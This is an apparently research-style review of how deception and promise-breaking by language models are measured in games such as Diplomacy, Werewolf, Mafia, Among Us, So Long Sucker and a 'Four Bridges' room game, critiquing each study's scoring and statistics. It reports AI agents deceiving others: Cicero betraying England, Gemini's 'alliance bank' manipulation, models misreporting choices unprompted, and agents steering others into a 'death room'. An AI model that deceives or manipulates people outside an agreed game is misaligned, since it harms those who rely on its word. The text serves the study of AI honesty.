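A log of messages and orders shows whether France kept its promise, but not what it was planning when it replied. France may have wanted Munich all along, or it may have changed its mind later when Italy warned it that Germany was about to attack. Such a warning in the log would make a change of mind more likely, but France could still have been lying from the start.

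The scorer also has to check whether anyone released France from its promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested models in scripted workplace chats and found that smaller models kept promises even after the recipient had released them. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. A simple count of kept promises would make the smaller models look especially reliable, even though they had missed or ignored the release.

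### Recording the plan

To tell deception from a change of mind, a tester needs to know what the player planned when it made the promise. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three frontier models for a private plan, then a public announcement, then a final action, in six games of ten rounds each. When a model's action differed from its announcement, the model had usually planned the difference in private. This was true of more than 90% of such cases in the conditions with the most deception.

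The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every promise in another. El Farol, where a broken promise can be harmless, was among the games with the most planned deception.

The prompts in *When Agents Lie* may also encourage deception. The model must state separately what it plans to do and what it will say, which suggests that the two may differ. It then sees its plan again before it writes the announcement. Running some games without asking for a plan would show whether asking for one changes how often models break promises.

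The absence of a stated plan doesn't show that a model was sincere. In the earlier experiment by Shi and colleagues, which assigned promises to the models, most models broke them without mentioning it.

### Cicero and the dispute over its honesty

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how Meta's Cicero chose its messages:

1. It predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far.
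2. A planning program refined these predictions and chose an "intent", a set of moves for Cicero and the player it was talking to.
3. A language model trained on about 40,000 online games with dialogue wrote several messages that fitted the intent.
4. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the intent or were strategically poor.

Cicero recalculated its intent whenever it sent or received a message, and played the latest one at the end of the turn. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it averaged more than twice the human players' average score and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

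Cicero's messages were based on the moves it planned, which was supposed to make it honest. Experts judged unfiltered messages for 126 situations and found 93% consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version whose messages were not based on planned moves. The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* quotes the makers' claim that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and one maker's remark that it sometimes changes its mind.

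Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, disputed this after reading the game transcripts. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany that Germany would invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England there, and once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany so. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero made the promise after planning the attack.

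Cicero's design could have allowed this without any message contradicting its plan at the time. It might have planned to help England while writing to England, then switched to planning to help Germany a moment later. *We need to talk about Cicero* accepts that this is possible but considers it an absurd way to think about deception, since England was misled either way. Cicero's recorded intent when it wrote to England would show whether this happened. But a player that changes its plans to suit whoever it is talking to is unreliable even if every message is sincere.

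The design also did little to keep Cicero's longer-term promises honest. It based messages on Cicero's real plan only for the current turn. For later turns, it used moves from a model that imitated human players, so an offer of a lasting alliance wasn't based on anything Cicero had planned to do.

### Counting Cicero's broken promises

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. They trained a program to translate messages into moves. A player broke a promise if the promised move was not among their final orders.

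Cicero won 20 of the games. By this measure, it broke a promise in 0.76% of its messages to people. People broke a promise in 1.5% of their messages to one another and 1.2% of those to Cicero. Yet people suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Asking players whom they trust is therefore a poor substitute for checking the orders.

These figures are only weak evidence that Cicero was more honest than the human players. About half of the broken promises that the detection program reported were false alarms, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It also detected only broken promises about particular moves, not broken alliances, and Cicero's design did least to keep its promises of alliance honest.

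The rates are also for broken promises per message rather than per promise. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat and people sent about 107. If many of Cicero's extra messages contained no promises, they would lower its rate without making Cicero more reliable.

### Language models without special training

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a harness that lets language models play Diplomacy without special training. It describes the board, lists the legal moves and gives each model a private diary. In their benchmark, the tested model always plays France, and the small model Devstral-Small controls the other six powers. Each model plays 20 games, with three rounds of negotiation per turn, up to the game year 1925. The score is

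last year survived + supply centres held + years remaining after a win.

In their preprint, Duffy and colleagues report 41.2 points for o3, 40.6 for Kimi K2 and 31.1 for Mistral-Small, with margins of about 1 to 4 points. The scoring seems to count years from 1900, so a player would get 25 points just for surviving until 1925. The score doesn't measure whether a model kept its promises.

To measure that, the researchers used GPT-4o to find the promises France made and to check them against its next orders. They did this for four models, with eight games each. The table shows the percentage of promises that each model broke:

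| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models keep promises that require little sacrifice and break those that limit their freedom. But part of the pattern may come from mistakes. A player can often keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, while supporting a unit requires a correctly written order. According to the preprint, models' support orders are frequently invalid, and the software rejected 6% to 14% of orders across all types. If a retry also fails, the software orders the unit to hold, which can look like a betrayal. In the MindGames Prisoner's Dilemma, the default move had the opposite effect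 and made a faulty agent look cooperative. Testers should therefore separately count promises that failed because of an invalid order.

A model's overall rate of broken promises also depends on which promises it makes. Kimi K2 broke 51% of its promises and Mistral-Small about 46%, but nearly half of Kimi K2's were promises to join attacks, a kind that all four models often broke. If both had made the same mix of promises as Gemini 2.5 Flash, each would have broken about 48%.

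The judge, GPT-4o, is another source of uncertainty. Duffy and colleagues compared its judgements of 50 messages at three randomness settings. The judgements matched 84% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.5. GPT-4o was therefore moderately consistent, but the comparison didn't test whether it identified promises correctly.

The harness tracks alliances by prompting each model after every round of negotiation to rate its relationship with the others, from enemy (−2) to ally (+2). o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours even when it had a large army. The researchers wondered whether these good relations made it less likely to attack, so they also ran games without talk. o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without talk and by 0.65 with it. The change fits their explanation, but the results vary so much between games that it could easily be due to chance.

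### Welfare Diplomacy and the value of peace

Standard Diplomacy is zero-sum across all seven players, so two allies can help each other only at the expense of the rest. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, changed the scoring so that peace can benefit everyone. The game lasts a fixed number of years and has no winner. Each year, a player earns

welfare points = supply centres held − military units,

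and tries to earn as many points as possible.

Suppose two neighbours have five centres each. If both keep five units, neither earns anything. If both disband all but one, each earns four points a year. But if only one disarms, the other can seize the undefended centres, then disarm too and earn more than before. In the standard game, disarming earns nothing and makes a player easier to attack, so the scoring rule determines whether a player who disarms is cooperating or making a mistake.

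The choice of welfare measure matters too. Mukobi and colleagues use root Nash welfare, which multiplies the seven players' average yearly points and takes the seventh root:

W = (u₁ × u₂ × … × u₇)^(1/7).

If every player earns 4 points a year, W is 4. If six players earn 4.5 and one earns 1, W falls to about 3.6 but the total stays the same, so a tester who used the total would miss the inequality. If one player earns nothing, W is zero however well the others do.

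When copies of the same model played together, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 achieved higher welfare than players who moved at random, but several other models of the time did not. Players captured fewer of each other's centres than in standard Diplomacy, which suggests that incentives, as well as the model, affect how often players attack.

The researchers then tested whether the peace would survive a hostile player, which they called an exploiter. It behaved like GPT-4 until the others had disarmed or three years had passed, then switched to a program trained for conquest. Near the end, it disarmed to collect points. Even a single exploiter benefited from this strategy. The models often failed to defend themselves and kept attributing peaceful motives to a player already attacking them.

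High welfare among copies can therefore hide a serious weakness. Mukobi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of the game, early disarmament can be an equilibrium, but only if the other players would punish an attacker. The language models disarmed but failed to punish attackers. The evidence is limited because the researchers ran only five games per condition and tested each combination of exploiters once.

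### So Long Sucker

So Long Sucker, a four-player game from 1950, makes betrayal almost unavoidable. Players place coloured chips on piles and capture a pile by playing a chip of the same colour as the one directly below it. A player who runs out of chips needs another player's help to stay in, but only one player can win.

A self-published study from January 2026, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, had Gemini 3 Flash play against GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B in 146 games. In some games, Gemini offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank" and return them later, then announced that the bank had closed. According to the study, Gemini never technically lied. But a scorer can check whether a player who promised to return chips did so, and count the promise as broken if not.

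In 16 further games, four copies of Gemini played one another. They never mentioned an alliance bank but referred 377 times to a "rotation" in which they took turns. The study concludes that Gemini exploits weaker opponents and cooperates with equals. It also reports that each copy won about a quarter of the games, but this isn't evidence of fairness, because four copies of one model always win a quarter on average.

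The study's headline result is that Gemini's win rate rose from 9% in short games to 90% in long ones as its manipulation took effect. But a summary of the same experiment, Apart Research's *Deception Scales*, separates the games with and without talk:

| Gemini's win rate | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| Without talk | 9.3% | 70.0% |
| With talk | 34.9% | 90.0% |

The headline compares short games without talk to long games with it. Gemini's win rate rose by about 61 percentage points from short to long games even when nobody could talk, so it must have become better at something other than persuasion. Judging by the percentages, each long-game condition appears to have had only ten games. If so, Gemini won nine with talk and seven without.

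*Deception Scales* bases many of its labels on phrases. It counts "look at the board" and "as promised" as signs of gaslighting, although a player can say either truthfully. Comparing private thoughts with public messages is a better method. In one case, Gemini privately planned to eliminate Yellow while telling Yellow that they could both win. But the study also lists nine contradictions between private and public statements for GPT-OSS, which never used the tool for private thoughts, so it isn't clear how these were found.

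A later version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* adds 605 games in which one person played against three models. People won 88.4% of them, and Gemini's alliance bank hardly appeared. Perhaps Gemini behaves differently with strong opponents, or people eliminated it before it could try this. People finished only a tenth of the sessions they started. The study argues that they weren't quitting to avoid defeat, because few had been eliminated when they left. But some could have left when they saw they were losing.

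A better study would have to separate an opponent's strength from its similarity to Gemini, because copies of Gemini are equally strong but also reason and write like it. The tester could add both strong opponents from other companies and handicapped copies of Gemini, such as copies with less time to reason. All groups should play many games of the same length, with and without conversation between players. People who don't know which model wrote a message should label the promises and threats, and a program should check whether players returned chips as promised.

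### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What the tester needs | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Final results | Tactical skill, luck or weak opponents |
| Group welfare | Payoffs that can rise for everyone | Playing only with copies, which may hide how easy a model is to exploit |
| Promises kept | Messages, moves and a definition of a promise | Vague wording, invalid moves or very few promises |
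| Response to betrayal | Opponents that break their word at known moments | A player that fails to notice and so looks forgiving |
| Change with the opponent's strength | The same game against weak and strong opponents | Opponents that also differ in style or similarity |

Win rates are the easiest measure to collect, but they are a poor measure of negotiation. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues let some copies communicate in different ways while the others stayed silent. The most helpful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, while playing as France instead of Russia, a mid-strength power, added 2.8.

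Reports of promise-keeping rates should include the number and type of promises. A player that kept thirty-six of forty promises may have been more useful to its allies than one that made only two easy promises and kept both. Diplomacy's rules allow players to break promises, so a low rate isn't in itself a sign of misalignment.

Response to betrayal is easiest to measure in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. 404 Media's *Gemini is strict and punitive while ChatGPT is catastrophically cooperative researchers say* describes a tournament that measured how often each model cooperated after each of the four possible results of the previous round. Anthropic's model was the most likely to cooperate after a betrayal. Whether that is a strength depends on the opponent. Forgiveness can restore cooperation after a mistake, but the models in Welfare Diplomacy lost their centres by trusting a player that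 kept attacking.

Duffy and colleagues offer a more efficient way to study such choices in Diplomacy. They save one important moment and replay it 30 to 120 times under different conditions, using about an eightieth of the text that full games would need. They used this method to test prompts and persuasion, but a tester could also use it to study betrayal, for example by replaying the moment after France promises to support Germany and changing only how well Germany has defended Munich. If France keeps its promise when Munich is defended and attacks when it isn't, its loyalty probably depends on what it can gain.

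## Measuring deception and its detection in hidden-role games

A scorer has to wait for a player's next move to catch a broken promise. In a hidden-role game, players also lie about settled facts, such as which side they are on, and a scorer can check those lies immediately.

Most of these games descend from Mafia, which Dimitry Davidoff created in 1986 (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026, *Hidden in Plain Text*). Werewolf is the same game with a different story. Mafia members know one another, while the other players, called the town, know only their own roles. The mafia kills a player each night, and the survivors vote to expel one player each day. The town wins by expelling every mafia member, and the mafia wins once it makes up at least half of the survivors. In many versions, a seer or detective learns one player's role each night.

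The software deals the roles and carries out the night actions, so its log records both the true state of the game and what each player has learned. If a werewolf says "I'm the seer, and I checked Tom last night", the log shows that no such check took place. But researchers can't use the log to check a remark such as "Tom is too quiet".

### Honest falsehoods and accidental truths

In One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short version of Werewolf with a single night and a single vote, a player can make a false statement without lying. Each player receives a card, and three spare cards lie in the middle. One player, the Troublemaker, may swap two other players' cards without looking at them, and each player's side depends on the card they end up with.

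Suppose Maria is the only Werewolf and Tom is a Villager. A lone Werewolf may look at one spare card, and Maria sees the Drunk. The Troublemaker then swaps Maria's card with Tom's, so Tom is now the Werewolf, but neither of them knows it.

| Statement | True? | Does the speaker believe it? | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom: "I'm a Villager" | No | Yes | An honest mistake |
| Maria: "I'm a Villager" | Yes | No | A lie that happens to be true |
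| Maria: "I'm the Seer" | No | No | An ordinary lie |
| Maria: "One of the spare cards is the Drunk" | Yes | Yes | A misleading truth, if she wants to pass for the Seer |

For a deception to succeed, a listener must also believe the falsehood the speaker intended. If Maria falsely claims to be the Seer and nobody believes her, she has lied without deceiving anyone.

### Labelling statements by what the speaker knew

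Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, built a test called MIDA from videos of people playing One Night Ultimate Werewolf. Models have to judge 2,360 statements, and the correct label depends on what the speaker knew at the time. If K is the speaker's private knowledge and φ is the claim, the label is

- TRUE if K implies φ,
- FALSE if K implies that φ is false,
- NEUTRAL otherwise.

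Tom's statement is therefore TRUE, and both of Maria's claims about her role are FALSE. Under the rulebook, a guess is NEUTRAL even if it turns out to be right, and so are questions, plans and opinions, whatever their purpose.

This rule identifies lies well but misses other kinds of deception. Maria's remark about the Drunk counts as TRUE. A werewolf who protects a partner by saying "I don't think Kaelan is a Werewolf" gets a NEUTRAL label, even though the speaker knows Kaelan is one. A player with few FALSE labels may be honest or good at misleading people without lying. Experience also seems to matter, since 18.9% of novices' claims about their own identity were false, compared with 51.6% of experienced players' claims.

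The researchers recorded the night actions by hand, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then labelled the statements. People checked a fifth of the statements from the novice games and agreed with 96.6% of the labels. Most conversation is NEUTRAL and easy to label, so overall agreement can be high even if many of the other labels are wrong. The sample had roughly 160 statements, which means people changed five or six labels. The published accuracy figures imply that only about 45 of the statements were TRUE or FALSE, the labels that matter. If every change involved one of those, about one in eight of them was wrong. The checkers also revised existing labels instead of starting from scratch, which may have made them more likely to agree.

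The same imbalance makes the models' scores hard to interpret. On the novice games, a program that always answers NEUTRAL scores 84.5%, and all 12 models, which date from 2024 and 2025, scored lower. Qwen2.5-VL-7B came closest with 76.4%, but it didn't identify a single lie. If the NEUTRAL statements are excluded, Llama-3-8B comes first with 68.5%, but it didn't identify any lies either, presumably because it called almost everything TRUE.

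A model's overall score can rise while it gets worse at classifying TRUE and FALSE statements. When Kang and colleagues removed the earlier conversation, GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy rose from 66.3% to 72.2%, but its accuracy on TRUE and FALSE statements fell from 39.4% to 13.4%. A tester should therefore report how many lies a detector catches and how many honest statements it wrongly flags.

### What random voting achieves

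Win rates also need a baseline. One example is the win rate when every vote expels a random player, in a six-player game that has two mafia and no special roles and starts at night.

1. The mafia kills a townsperson, which leaves two mafia members and three townspeople.
2. The first vote expels a mafia member with probability 2/5. Otherwise two players remain on each side and the mafia wins.
3. If the town is still in the game, the mafia kills again, which leaves one mafia member and two townspeople.
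4. The second vote expels the last mafia member with probability 1/3. Otherwise one player remains on each side and the mafia wins.

The town therefore wins

2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15,

or about 13% of games, and the mafia wins the other 87% without having to persuade anyone. A model that wins 80% of its games as mafia may look like a skilled liar, but its opponents did better than chance. A town that wins 30% has more than doubled its baseline. Real mafia members can also vote together, so a town that votes at random would do even worse against them.

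This is another reason to report results by role. With random voting, a player who is mafia in half its games wins 50% of them, while one who is mafia in a sixth of its games wins about 26%. Testers who ranked players by overall win rate would place the first far above the second, although neither has shown any skill.

The baseline also depends on the number of players. Under the same assumptions, the town wins about 23% of games with eight players, two of them mafia. Special roles change the baseline too, as do invalid moves, which were common in the MindGames competition's Secret Mafia.

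### Winning without deceiving

Even a win rate for one role may be a poor measure of deception. Mirakhor tested this with AmongUs-X, the second project in the thesis that introduced BEACON. It uses Among Us, a digital hidden-role game like Mafia. Crewmates carry out tasks on a spaceship while impostors pretend to do the same and kill crewmates when nobody is looking. The players then hold meetings and vote on whom to eject. The simulator records where everyone has been, so it can check alibis.

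The benchmark covers 21 models and more than 8,700 games. At fixed points in each meeting, the software asks players what they believe about one another, and it uses the answers to score skills such as detection and deception. Mirakhor then compared these scores with ratings based on wins:

| Rating | Skill | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| As crewmate | Detecting impostors | 0.81 |
| As impostor | Surviving | 0.47 |
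| As impostor | Deceiving | 0.22 |

The pattern was the same with Elo, Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill ratings, so the choice of rating system doesn't explain it. An impostor can win by killing without witnesses, or because the crewmates suspect one another.

The thesis's conclusion that win-based ratings "miss impostor deception entirely" goes a little too far. With only about 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 could come from no relationship or from a moderately strong one. The models' deception scores also varied too little for any rating to follow them closely. Every model scored slightly below zero when it played against copies of itself. Still, the result shows that a high impostor rating is poor evidence of skilled lying.

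When models played against copies of themselves, those that were best at detecting impostors tended to survive less well as impostors (a correlation of −0.62). This doesn't show that good detectors are bad liars, because an impostor playing against copies of a good detector has harder opponents. A fair comparison needs the same crew for every impostor.

Players in the game sometimes make false statements by mistake. Crewmates hallucinated at a rate of 26.3% before Mirakhor added a filter that checks what players say, and the filter cut this to 7.8%. A crewmate who invents a sighting has no reason to deceive anyone. Impostors may make the same mistake, so a tester who counts every false alibi as a lie could overestimate how much impostors lie.

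Asking listeners about their beliefs before and after a statement lets a tester measure its effect. Suppose listeners put the chance that the speaker is an impostor at 50% on average just before the speaker gives an alibi, and at 35% just after. The alibi may have lowered suspicion, or suspicion may already have been falling. Replaying the same moment without the alibi would help to tell which. Testers should also run some games without questions, because asking players whom they suspect could make them more suspicious.

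### When speakers label their own honesty

Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, collected labels from both speakers and listeners. Their Werewolf games have eight players: four villagers, two werewolves, a seer and a doctor. After each statement, the speaker privately reports whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it left something out, distorted the facts, changed the subject or made something up. The other players rate how suspicious the statement seems from 0 to 1. The software keeps a running score,

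new suspicion = 0.7 × latest rating + 0.3 × previous suspicion.

Average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over a game, while suspicion of villagers stayed at around 45%. This suggests that listeners get better at telling the two apart.

The speakers' own labels are less useful:

| Role | Statements | Statements the speaker called deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Villager | 150 | 107 (71%) |
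| Werewolf | 74 | 56 (76%) |
| Seer | 61 | 45 (74%) |
| Doctor | 39 | 27 (69%) |

Villagers called their own statements deceptive nearly as often as werewolves did, even though villagers have almost nothing to hide. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers were reporting hedging and cautious omissions. A player may withhold information out of caution rather than to deceive, but both are counted as deception.

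When listeners called a statement deceptive, the speaker's label agreed about 72% of the time, but random accusations would have been right almost as often because speakers labelled about 70% of all statements deceptive. Overall, listeners were right 52% of the time, and they could have reached about 70% by flagging everything. The labels explain some of these errors, because a listener who sensibly trusts a cautious villager can be counted as wrong.

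In the 100 games of *WOLF*, werewolves won 70, villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. The villagers' 10% is below the 23% they would win if players were expelled at random in an eight-player game without special roles. The comparison is rough because *WOLF* requires a majority to expel a player, which makes it harder for villagers to win.

The paper's figures also conflict. The summary reports 7,320 statements, with werewolves deceiving in 31% of their turns, but the table of roles covers 324 statements, and werewolves called 76% of theirs deceptive. At the reported average of 32.4 statements per game, 324 statements would come from 10 games, not 100. According to the text, listeners catch fabrications more reliably than omissions, but in the table they flag 40.1% of fabrications and 57.5% of omissions. The design is worth borrowing, but these conflicts make the numbers unreliable.

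### Avalon, and what the rules already reveal

Avalon has a Good majority and an Evil minority whose members know one another. Players choose a team for each quest, and an Evil player on the team can secretly sabotage the quest. *AvalonBench* turned the game into a test for language model agents in 2023.

In the standard game, Good players also have reasons to deceive, since one of them, Merlin, has to stay hidden or risk losing the game for their side. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) therefore looks for deception in individual messages instead of treating everything Evil players say as deceptive. *AVCORP* (2026) uses a simpler version with three Good players, two Evil players and no Merlin. It argues that earlier datasets label what players say without connecting it to why they say it.

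Avalon also shows how a detector can do well without understanding other players. Suppose you are a Good player in the simpler version, and two of the other four players, A, B, C and D, are Evil. There are six possible Evil pairs. A and B go on a quest, and it fails, so at least one of them must be Evil. This rules out only the pair C and D. If the other five pairs are equally likely, the chance that A is Evil rises from 50% to 60%.

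A model that now gives A a 60% chance has applied the rules correctly but hasn't inferred anything from the conversation. To measure inference about other players, a tester can calculate the probabilities the rules imply after each quest and score only how much the model improves on them. The tester should also ask separate questions about the rules, because a model that still thinks C and D could both be Evil has made a logical error, even if it judges other players well.

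### Comparing language models with people

Kao and colleagues asked whether language models deceive better than people do. They ran 35 Mafia games in which GPT-4o controlled all ten players, and compared them with 28 games among people recruited online. GPT-4-Turbo then read the daytime conversations, without the players' roles, and guessed which two players were mafia.

| Result | GPT-4o games | Human games |
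|---|---|---|
| Found at least one mafia member | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| The same, by random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Found both | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| The same, by random guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

They conclude that language models are better at this kind of deception because the models' mafia members were harder to find. The evidence is weak because the human games had slightly fewer players on average, which makes guessing easier. Measured against random guessing, the gap in the first row shrinks from 6.3 percentage points to about 4.

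The samples are also small, and the averages count each game several times, once for each day of conversation the detector had seen. Kao and colleagues don't report a significance test, but the gap would not be significant even if all these transcripts were independent. On the fourth day the order reverses, with the detector finding a mafia member in seven of nine GPT-4o games and five of eight human ones.

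GPT-4o's games also had much longer transcripts than people's, with almost four times as many messages and an average of 110 words per message instead of 6. The detector improved as it saw more days, which Kao and colleagues take as evidence that long transcripts didn't confuse it. But with more days it also saw more of who voted for whom and who died, so it could have improved even if the length made its task harder.

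The detector's accuracy also measures lying only indirectly. The study counts everything that mafia members say as lies, even true statements. And mafia members are hard to find when the townspeople sound just as suspicious, which can happen if one model writes everyone's lines in the same style. A better comparison would put people and models in the same games, limit the length of messages, and have both human and model judges guess the roles.

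### Whether wording reveals the role

If liars had a recognisable way of speaking, a detector could identify them without knowing the facts. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for one in 5,404 public statements from 150 Chinese-language Werewolf games played by 12 models.

Cui and colleagues first show how such a search can go wrong. A simple text classifier distinguished wolves from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy. But the same method distinguished the seer and the villagers' other special roles from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, although all of these players are on the same side. The classifier may therefore only be recognising what each role has to talk about, such as the seer's inspections, rather than detecting lies. To address this, they compared ordinary wolves only with ordinary villagers, and adjusted for the model and the length of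 the statement.

Wolves still used slightly more words that express certainty and slightly more that express uncertainty, each by about 0.07 dictionary matches per 100 words. They also seemed to use more emotional language, by 0.139 matches, but the difference fell to 0.002 without the word *tai* ("too"). This word can appear in phrases such as "too much of a coincidence", which don't necessarily indicate emotion or lying.

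Three people who rated 392 statements without knowing the roles found wolves more emotional, more self-focused, more eager to appear trustworthy and more likely to over-explain. Their emotion ratings had a correlation of only 0.157 with the dictionary's, so the two methods mostly measured different things. The raters' close agreement shows that they applied the instructions consistently, but the instructions could still describe something other than deception.

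Five language models then classified single statements as coming from a wolf or a villager, after seeing two examples of each. They were right between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time, on a set where guessing gives 50%. This accuracy would be of limited use in a real game, because wolves are a minority. If a model correctly classifies 65% of each side's statements, and a third of all statements come from wolves, fewer than half of the statements it flags will be from wolves.

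Cui and colleagues tested whether the role itself changes the wording by taking 200 moments when a villager had spoken and having six models write a new statement for each. When the prompt said the player was a wolf who should talk like a villager, expressions of certainty rose by 0.164 matches per 100 words compared with an ordinary villager prompt. This experiment is closer to a causal test, but the wolf prompt changed both the player's identity and its goal, so either could have caused the increase.

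Cui and colleagues are careful about what they claim their measures validate, since they didn't check whether any statement was true. A wolf may state a fact, a villager may be mistaken, and wolves know things that villagers don't. The results therefore describe how models talk when they play a wolf, not specifically when they lie. The study also had no human players for comparison, so the results can't show that these habits are specific to language models.

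### Choosing a source of labels

| Source | What it can show | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Game log | Whether a claim contradicted what the speaker knew | Missing misleading truths and opinions |
| Role | Which side the speaker was on | Counting a mafia member's true statements as lies |
| Speaker's report | What the speaker says it intended | Accepting the speaker's own idea of deception, or another lie |
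| Human judges | How a statement comes across | Mistaking agreement between judges for accuracy |
| Model judges | A quick verdict on a large number of statements | Favouring the most common label, or sharing the players' blind spots |
| Listeners' beliefs | Whether people changed their minds | Crediting a statement with a change that something else caused |

For most tests, the game log is the best place to start. A program or a judge extracts each claim about roles and night actions, and the log shows whether the speaker knew it was false. The tester can then divide the number of lies by the number of checkable claims, separately for each role. Dividing by all statements would make talkative players look more honest, as counting per message may have done for Cicero.

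Someone still has to extract claims from free conversation, and model judges are most useful and need the most checking at this step. People should label a sample before seeing the model's answers. The sample should include extra TRUE and FALSE statements, since a random one would be mostly small talk that everyone labels the same way.

The speaker's private report can help to separate lies from mistakes, provided that the prompt defines deception narrowly enough to exclude caution. If a werewolf gives a false account of the previous night but its private notes contain the same error, it has probably lost track of the game. Listeners' beliefs show whether a lie worked. Testers should report how many lies a model tells and how much it misleads listeners as separate scores, because a model might tell many lies that nobody believes or mislead everyone with a few true statements.

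## Deciding when conduct in a game is evidence about alignment

Players of Werewolf and poker accept that others may deceive them. A lie or bluff in these games therefore shows that a player can mislead, but not that it would mislead someone who hadn't agreed to play. So a tester can label every lie in a game correctly and still not know whether any of them reflects badly on the player.

Researchers differ in how they treat lies told as part of a game. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which trained a model for Werewolf, compares deception there to bluffing in poker, an accepted part of the game. *AI Deception* counts lies in Hoodwinked, a text game about a secret killer in a house, as AI deception, although players must lie to win. *The Traitors* (2025) assigns some agents the goal of deceiving the rest and presents this as a way to study deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends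 to share its developers' goals. But a model that plays a traitor on request is doing what its developers asked.

The usual reply is that the ability to deceive matters for safety whatever the motive, because a system that can keep a false story consistent is more dangerous than one that can't. In Hoodwinked, larger models killed more often and were better at talking the others out of banishing them. If a model's lies regularly fool the other players, its developers have a reason not to trust what it says elsewhere. The argument doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because a model that would never lie to its users could get the same score.

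The argument from permission covers only the people who agreed to play and the lies that the rules allow, so it doesn't excuse a player that tampers with the software or lies to the tester about how it won. The argument is also weaker when nobody assigned the player the role of liar. A model that could have done well honestly but chose to lie has shown a preference for lying, even if the rules allowed it.

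### Conditions for measuring a propensity

A game can show a tendency to deceive if it meets four conditions:

1. The player knows of an honest option, and choosing it doesn't mean certain defeat.
2. Nobody tells the player to deceive or gives it a role that requires deception.
3. Deception pays more than honesty, and the tester has measured how much more.
4. The tester also runs a version without that gain and keeps everything else the same.

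A version of the game in which the model gains nothing by misreporting its choice helps to separate deception from carelessness. A model that mixes up options A and B will misreport just as often in that version as in the original.

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested 18 models, with 144 trials per condition. The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The model chose first and wrote a message to its opponent, who then chose. In one control, every payoff was zero. In another, the opponent chose first, so the message came too late to matter. Eleven models misreported their choice significantly more often in the main game than with zero payoffs, and also more often than when the opponent chose first.

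Only four models also misreported more in Matching Pennies than in a stag hunt, where both players can get their best result together. Taylor and Bergen report a payoff effect in just those four after correcting for multiple comparisons. The count seems to be this low because of the stag hunt comparison, since most of the differences from the zero-payoff game would survive such a correction. But the stag hunt is a poor control because players can have a reason to mislead there too. In 244 of the 310 mismatches, a model claimed to choose the risky cooperative option when it had chosen the safe one.

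This is good evidence that some models mislead selectively, without being told to, when doing so could benefit them. It is weaker evidence of bad character, because Matching Pennies is zero-sum, so a sensible opponent ignores the message, as in poker.

### Withholding a warning

The game that Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) designed in *Four Bridges* gives the other players more reason to listen. Four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three contain food, and the fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses a point. One agent learns from the software which room that is, and the others don't know that anyone has been told. An agent alone in a food room earns 2 points, two who share earn 1 each, and three or more earn nothing.

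These payoffs give the informed agent a small reason to keep quiet. If everyone avoids the death room, four agents must fit into three food rooms. At best, two eat alone and two share, for a total of 6 points and an average of 1.5. If one agent enters the death room, the other three can each earn 2, and the total falls to 5. An informed agent that would otherwise be as likely as the others to share therefore gains about half a point by keeping quiet.

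The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 runs with eight frontier models. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly enough to include silence. Grok 4.6 mostly withheld what it knew or went along with a plan that put someone else in the death room (69% of its runs), while Claude Opus 5 actively proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs. The prompt says that the informed agent's knowledge is secret, and a model might take this as an instruction not to share it, which could excuse silence but doesn't explain sending someone to the death room.

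When the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90% to zero. Some models lied more directly instead. The number of runs with false statements about a room or the agent's own knowledge rose from one to 42, and in 39 of those the agent denied having the information. Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal made a large difference only to Claude Opus 5, whose deception rate fell from 100% to 76%.

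Neither change removes the gain from deception. A tester could remove it by adding a fourth food room, so that everyone could eat alone and the informed agent would lose nothing by warning the others. The gain also seems to have been small in actual play. The informed agent ended up alone with food in 91% of runs, with little difference between honest and deceptive behavior. One reason may be that the others often distrusted warnings. Even when the informed agent named the death room, somebody entered it in 81% of runs.

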